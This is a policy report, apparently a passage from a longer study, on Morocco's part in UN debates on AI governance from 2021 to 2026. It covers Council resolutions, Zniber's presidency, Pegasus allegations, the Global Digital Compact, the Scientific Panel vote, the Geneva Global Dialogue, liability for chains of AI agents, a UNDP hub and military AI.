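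The study appeared on 18 June 2026 and concentrates on AI (University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026)). Its main recommendation is that states carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking systematically for risks, preventing them and repairing any harm. This applies whether a government is developing, using, buying or selling an AI system, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The study is the most substantial product of the series so far. It has no legal force of its own, but it interprets obligations that states already have, so a regulator or campaigner can use it to argue that a government is breaking existing law.

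### What Morocco did on its own

The UN's record and the South Korean government both name Morocco as a main sponsor of the 2025 resolution. ARTICLE 19's *UN* says that the six countries jointly led the adoption of resolution 53/29. None of these sources says which country proposed which paragraph.

Morocco is one of six countries behind the technology resolutions, but it does not lead them, and it has also said little about them in public. South Korea spoke for the group in September 2021 and July 2025. In the 2025 debate, Brazil also spoke on its own behalf, arguing that the UN was the right place to discuss regulation of new technologies. Japan, Germany, Chile and Czechia spoke too. Morocco did not, although it was a member of the Council. Its ambassador, Omar Zniber, had spoken earlier that morning, when he introduced the resolution on corruption for a group of nine countries and described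 Morocco's own anti-corruption policies.

### Zniber's presidency

Zniber was president of the Council in 2024 and made AI one of his priorities. On 14 February he appointed ambassadors Marc Bichler of Luxembourg, Muhammadou Kah of The Gambia and Yun of South Korea to lead discussions on AI, new technology and the digital divide. He wanted them to examine what the Council was already doing about AI and what more it should do, according to *Co-facilitation, New Tech. & A.I. and the Digital Divide* by Luxembourg's Permanent Mission in Geneva. They were also to produce recommendations for the Summit of the Future, which took place in New York that September.

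The three presented a first paper in April. It covers a great deal, from crop disease to the possibility that AI escapes human control. The Human Rights Council co-facilitators (2024) argued that unequal access to AI threatens the right to development and freedom from discrimination, and they suggested new UN experts on data and AI. In July they published eight draft recommendations in *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (2024). The main ones were:

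- a task force, with members from all regions, to make the Council's work on technology more coherent;
- possibly an independent expert on AI, data and the digital divide;
- regular reporting on AI when the Council reviews each country's human rights record;
- continuation of the process under later presidents.

On 3 September Zniber chaired a high-level discussion at the Council. He said he had sent the ambassadors' findings and some ideas of his own to the president of the General Assembly, according to an unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council*. The head of the ITU praised him for having "prioritized the pressing issues" of AI and the digital divide (Bogdan-Martin (2024), in *Human Rights Council*). The appointments and papers show that Zniber had put AI on the Council's agenda, and they are better evidence of this than the praise, since guests at such events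 tend to be polite about the host.

Lasting results are harder to find. In October 2024, Luxembourg and The Gambia consulted other states on a draft resolution to strengthen the Council's work on AI (UN Human Rights Council's *Informal consultations on the draft resolution on strengthening the HRC's work* (2024)), but its outcome is unclear. The official summary of resolution 59/11 includes neither a task force nor a new expert. But the regular meetings in that resolution address the same problem of coherence, and Yun worked on both, so he may have carried over part of the idea.

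Zniber spoke for the whole Council as its president, so his 2024 speeches are not statements of Moroccan policy. His choice of subject still fit Morocco's interests, because he discussed AI together with the digital divide, as Hilale does in New York.

### Human rights defenders and spyware

In April 2025 the Council adopted a Norwegian-led resolution on protecting human rights defenders from the misuse of new technologies. It is tougher than anything in the South Korean series. The revised draft of 28 March, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025), calls on states to stop "the targeted use of spyware against human rights defenders" and opposes internet shutdowns and the use of face recognition for mass surveillance. ISHR reported that some governments, which it did not name, tried to weaken the text with amendments, but the Council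 adopted it without a vote.

Morocco is not among the draft's 53 sponsors. This is weak evidence of opposition, because states could still sign during the following week and do not have to explain why they haven't. Of the six countries in the technology core group, only Austria and Denmark had sponsored the draft by then, while Morocco, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea had not. As a Council member, Morocco could have asked for a vote, but no state did.

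Spyware is nevertheless a sensitive subject for Morocco. In 2019 Amnesty International reported that someone had targeted two Moroccan human rights defenders with Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In July 2021, five days after the Council adopted resolution 47/23, Amnesty and a group of news organizations led by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories alleged that Morocco had used Pegasus widely, including against journalists. Morocco denied ever acquiring it, demanded proof and sued Amnesty and Forbidden Stories for defamation in Paris. The court ruled the case inadmissible in 2022, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

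Amnesty's technical tests can show that Pegasus reached a phone, but they do not directly identify who operated the spyware. The case against Morocco therefore depends largely on who the targets were and on NSO's statement that it sells only to governments. Resolution 47/23 treats unlawful surveillance as a violation of human rights, so if the allegations are true, Morocco was doing what it had just asked other states to avoid. But the core group's texts of 2021 and 2023 do not mention spyware, so Morocco could sponsor both without addressing the accusation.

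## The Global Digital Compact, the 2026 Global Dialogue and military AI

The UN's two newest AI institutions, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, come from the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Morocco supported the Compact in general terms, but there is little evidence of what it asked for during the negotiations. Morocco became more visible afterwards. In 2025 it promised $8 million for a regional programme with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), and in July 2026 it sent a minister and both its UN ambassadors to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.

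### How governments negotiated the Compact

Work on the Global Digital Compact took almost two years. It began in October 2022 under the UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden, who published a roadmap in January 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. They held meetings on single subjects that year, including one on AI in May. Zambia had replaced Rwanda by February 2024, when a new round of consultations started. The two ambassadors asked for written comments by 8 March and planned to present a first full draft on 5 April.

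In the outline of 23 February, the Compact's AI chapter was only a placeholder because of "ongoing UN discussions" that the ambassadors did not name. They probably meant the American-led talks on resolution 78/265. At the next meeting, on 29 February, Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' bloc at the UN. It asked why the chapter was empty and said that talks on General Assembly resolutions should not pre-empt the Compact, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024).

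The Assembly adopted the Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on reforming international cooperation. According to a United Nations summary, one of the Compact's aims is "enhancing international governance of artificial intelligence". Governments agreed to create a panel of scientists to assess AI, to start a dialogue on governing it, and to help developing countries build capacity.

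### Morocco's part in the talks

Digital Watch's country-by-country summaries of the consultations of 12 and 29 February 2024 have no entry for Morocco. Kenya spoke for itself at the first meeting, as did Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire at the second. An AI system wrote the summaries from recordings, and they contain mistakes. Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024), for example, describes Uganda as representing "the G7 nations". A short Moroccan statement could therefore be missing. It is also unclear whether Morocco sent written comments or spoke at any of the 2023 meetings.

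Morocco belongs to the G77 and the African Group, and both blocs took part in the discussions. Cuba spoke for the G77 at the AI meeting of 25 May 2023 (Group of 77, 2023). In February 2024 the G77 wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, with all countries participating as equals. It also asked for technology transfer and for commitments that outsiders could measure. Botswana, speaking for the African Group, linked the digital divide to reform of the global financial system and asked for respect for national sovereignty. It said that AI could help development but might also deepen inequalities.

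These statements are weak evidence of what any single member wanted. Paraguay aligned itself with the G77 in February 2024 and called for a leading UN role in digital technology, yet two years later it voted against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel. Eleven days after the G77 warned against letting Assembly resolutions pre-empt the Compact, the UN circulated the American draft with Morocco's name on it. Morocco could consistently support both texts, but the bloc's statement doesn't show which one Morocco considered more important.

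At an extraordinary African Union session on digital policy in June 2024, Morocco's delegation praised two African projects as contributions to the Compact. They were meant to "unify our digital transformation efforts in Africa", according to Assahifa's *Morocco Reiterates Determination to Promote Inclusive, Open and Secure Digital Future*. The projects were presumably the African Union's AI strategy and its African Digital Compact, which ministers endorsed at that session. The delegation also promised to help reduce the digital divide, as Barlaman Today's *Morocco eyes inclusive digital future for Africa* (2024) reported. Morocco was endorsing a common African position, but its statement did not address how the UN should govern AI.

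Aziz Akhannouch, Morocco's head of government, spoke at the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, according to Atalayar's *Akhannouch reaffirms Morocco's Autonomy Plan for the Sahara as the only solution*. He wanted Africa to be at the heart of the UN's priorities and talked about Morocco's targets for emissions and renewable energy, according to MAP. *Morocco's Commitment to Multilateralism*, an embassy account from Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that he also cited progress on social protection and food. None of these points is a position on the Compact's AI chapter. In the Assembly's annual debate, Akhannouch also declared "total support" for Guterres's initiatives, including the summit, according to a United Nations summary.

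Hilale was more specific in April 2026, long after the negotiations ended. He said the Compact had laid the foundations for a common framework, and that the question now was "who will set its rules, with what capacity, and for whose benefit" (Morocco World News, 2026). He argued that if technology developed faster than governments could regulate it, those who already had the data, money, skilled people and computing power would benefit most. The G77 had made a similar argument in 2024. His remarks show Morocco's current position but don't fill the gap in the earlier record.

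### The vote on the Scientific Panel

On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted the resolution that set out how the Panel and the Dialogue would work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The Panel's 40 members must publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They review existing research and have no power to regulate. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

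Guterres proposed 40 names, which the Assembly had to approve. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee. Tunisia's reason is unknown.

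Morocco was not among the four, so it did not side with the United States, its co-chair in the Group of Friends. Morocco either voted in favour or was one of the 72 member states that did not vote, and the UN's press summary does not list the states in either group. A yes vote seems more likely, because Morocco has since asked for universal rules on AI and took a prominent part in the Dialogue. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

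The press summary doesn't list the 40 members either, so it doesn't show whether any of them is Moroccan. Any Moroccan member would serve in a personal capacity and would not represent the government.

In July 2025, at Morocco's first national conference on AI, Hilale said Morocco had chosen to work with the United States while also signing up to "the Chinese initiative", according to Assahifa's *Morocco Positions Itself as Global Bridge-Builder in AI Governance, Says Omar Hilale*. He may have meant China's 2024 resolution, which Morocco sponsored, China's group of friends, or the Global AI Governance Initiative that China launched in October 2023. The remark makes Moroccan membership of the Chinese group somewhat more plausible but does not confirm it.

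The Panel is harder for Morocco to support than the 2024 resolutions, which it could sign without offending the United States or China because both backed them. In February 2026 the United States voted against the Panel's members, while China supported the Panel and wanted it to treat capacity building as a "core issue". A government that wants good relations with both countries has a reason to keep quiet during the vote, and the UN's summary does not mention a Moroccan speech.

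### Morocco at the Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres opened it by contrasting governance "by choice" with drift "by default", and named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *Le secrétaire général de l'ONU appelle à une IA sûre et inclusive* (2026). The Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report the same day, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's growing capabilities.

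More than 170 countries took part. Morocco sent Seghrouchni, then its digital minister, along with Zniber from Geneva and Hilale from New York, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026). Her ministry linked the visit to two national programmes, "AI Made in Morocco" and "Maroc Digital 2030", and to the aim of making Morocco a player in "sovereign" AI. Seghrouchni met France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, to discuss research, start-ups, skills and digital infrastructure.

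She had explained what she meant by sovereignty two weeks earlier at the UN's Open Source Week in New York, which Morocco co-organized. She said countries must be able to understand and develop technologies and decide how to use them (Moho Amer, 2026, *Morocco Outlines Digital Sovereignty Vision at UN Open Source Week*). Under what Morocco calls a "third digital way", it works with foreign technology companies but tries to keep control of what matters most. Open-source software suits this aim because a country can inspect and change it without the supplier's permission. A government still needs skilled staff and computing power to do much with it, so Morocco repeatedly raises capacity building.

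The Dialogue ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and cooperative system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Une conférence internationale appelle à un système mondial de gouvernance de l'IA* (2026). Participants also wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. Almost any government could accept such a conclusion, but Morocco's contribution was more specific.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

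On 7 July, in a high-level session on human rights at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Seghrouchni called for a new way of assigning responsibility for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and make decisions with little human direction. She described this as "probably one of the biggest legal challenges of this decade", according to the Moroccan government's portal Maroc.ma.

She was concerned about networks of agents in which each does part of a job and no single person is directly behind the final decision. Suppose a family applies for a housing grant. The first agent reads the scanned documents and mistakes a 1 for a 7 in the family's income. A second compares that income with tax records and reports a mismatch. A third treats the mismatch as a sign of fraud and refuses the grant, and no official looks at the file.

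To win compensation, the family would often have to prove whose fault caused the loss. The company that supplied the first agent can argue that a later check should have caught the misreading. The supplier of the third can say that its agent received bad data, and the ministry can say that it relied on both companies. Seghrouchni said it may be impossible to establish where and when an error occurred, or how much each participant is to blame. She added that the models' billions of parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, make this harder.

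She reportedly framed the problem as deciding which agent to hold responsible. But nobody can sue software or collect damages from it, so the law has to hold a person, a company or a public body responsible. For public services, a fairly simple option would be to make the ministry liable to the family whatever went wrong, and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers. The family would then not need to understand the system, but the ministry would still need detailed logs to find out which agent to fix and which supplier to pursue.

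Seghrouchni illustrated the scale with Morocco's 52 million administrative transactions a year. If AI agents handled all of them and made one harmful mistake in every 10,000, they would harm people 5,200 times a year. Her figure covers all transactions and does not show how many involve AI today.

This is the most specific point a Moroccan official is known to have made about AI at the UN. It takes up a theme from Morocco's work in the Human Rights Council, whose resolution 53/29 deals with responsibility and remedies for AI systems in general. Seghrouchni identified a case in which the usual remedies may fail. She left office three months later, and it is unclear whether her successor, Rahhou, will pursue the idea or whether Morocco will propose it for a UN text.

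### The Digital for Sustainable Development Hub

Morocco's main offer on capacity building is the Digital for Sustainable Development Hub, which it runs with UNDP. The programme is meant to help governments in Africa and the Arab world improve their digital services and use AI responsibly. Internet use in Africa had reached only 38% by 2024, according to UNDP (2025), so basic access is still a large part of the problem for many of these governments.

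The Hub started gradually. *Morocco Advocates for a Balanced Approach to AI Development*, from Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Seghrouchni said in March 2025 that Morocco would host one of the UN's centres of excellence for Africa and the Arab world. She may have meant the Hub. UNDP and Seghrouchni's ministry signed a cooperation agreement in Rabat that July, when UNDP described the Hub as "recently launched". Morocco formally launched it in New York in September, during the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches.

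The budget is $38 million over three years, according to the September announcement by UNDP (2025). It consists of:

- $8 million from the Moroccan government;
- $1 million from UNDP in kind, meaning staff, services or other help instead of cash;
- $29 million from sources that the announcement does not identify.

More than three quarters of the budget therefore has no named source. Other donors may have promised the money, or UNDP and Morocco may still have to raise it. Until that is clear, the $38 million is better read as the programme's planned budget than as secured funding.

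UNDP plans to test and expand AI services in health, education, climate resilience and public administration. The Hub is also supposed to work with a proposed AI and Data Science Alliance for Arab States and Africa, which would harmonize standards and train specialists. Ministers and officials from both regions discussed the alliance at the launch, but UNDP did not name any partner countries, and attending the launch did not commit their governments.

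Neither UNDP announcement reports results, as is normal for a new programme. By December 2026 more than a year had passed since the launch, and it is still unclear which countries the Hub has helped or what it has built. Even so, Morocco's contribution is more concrete than most government promises on AI at the UN. Unlike the requests for help in resolution 78/265, the Hub has a budget, a three-year period and one government that has committed its own money.

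### Military AI

Neither the Compact nor resolution 78/265 covers weapons, so governments discuss military AI separately. Morocco hosted an event on the subject at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 15 June 2026, alongside informal UN talks on AI in the armed forces. It hosted the event with the International Organization of La Francophonie, as president of the city's group of French-speaking ambassadors, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco Hosts Event on AI and Disarmament in Geneva* (2026). Speakers included representatives of France, the Red Cross and the UN's disarmament research institute, and Morocco's Royal Armed Forces took part.

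Zniber opened the event and asked for more attention to ethics. The Moroccan side then presented its approach to military AI, which includes data protection, respect for the chain of command, alignment with "national values", oversight throughout a system's life and "meaningful human control". The last phrase is common in debates on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The idea is that a person must have real influence over the use of force and not merely approve what a machine suggests. Governments disagree about how much influence is enough, and Morocco did not specify an amount in its reported remarks.

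France's ambassador for disarmament, Anne Lazar-Sury, took a similar position. She stressed strict human oversight and the chain of command but also said that AI could make armed forces more effective. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross was more concerned with risks such as biased algorithms and attacks on the wrong targets. The North Africa Post does not mention any speaker calling for a treaty or a ban.

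Morocco's votes on the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons would show its policy better than a side event does, but the newspaper does not mention them. Readers cannot infer those votes from what Morocco said in Geneva, because a government can support "meaningful human control" without wanting a treaty to require it.
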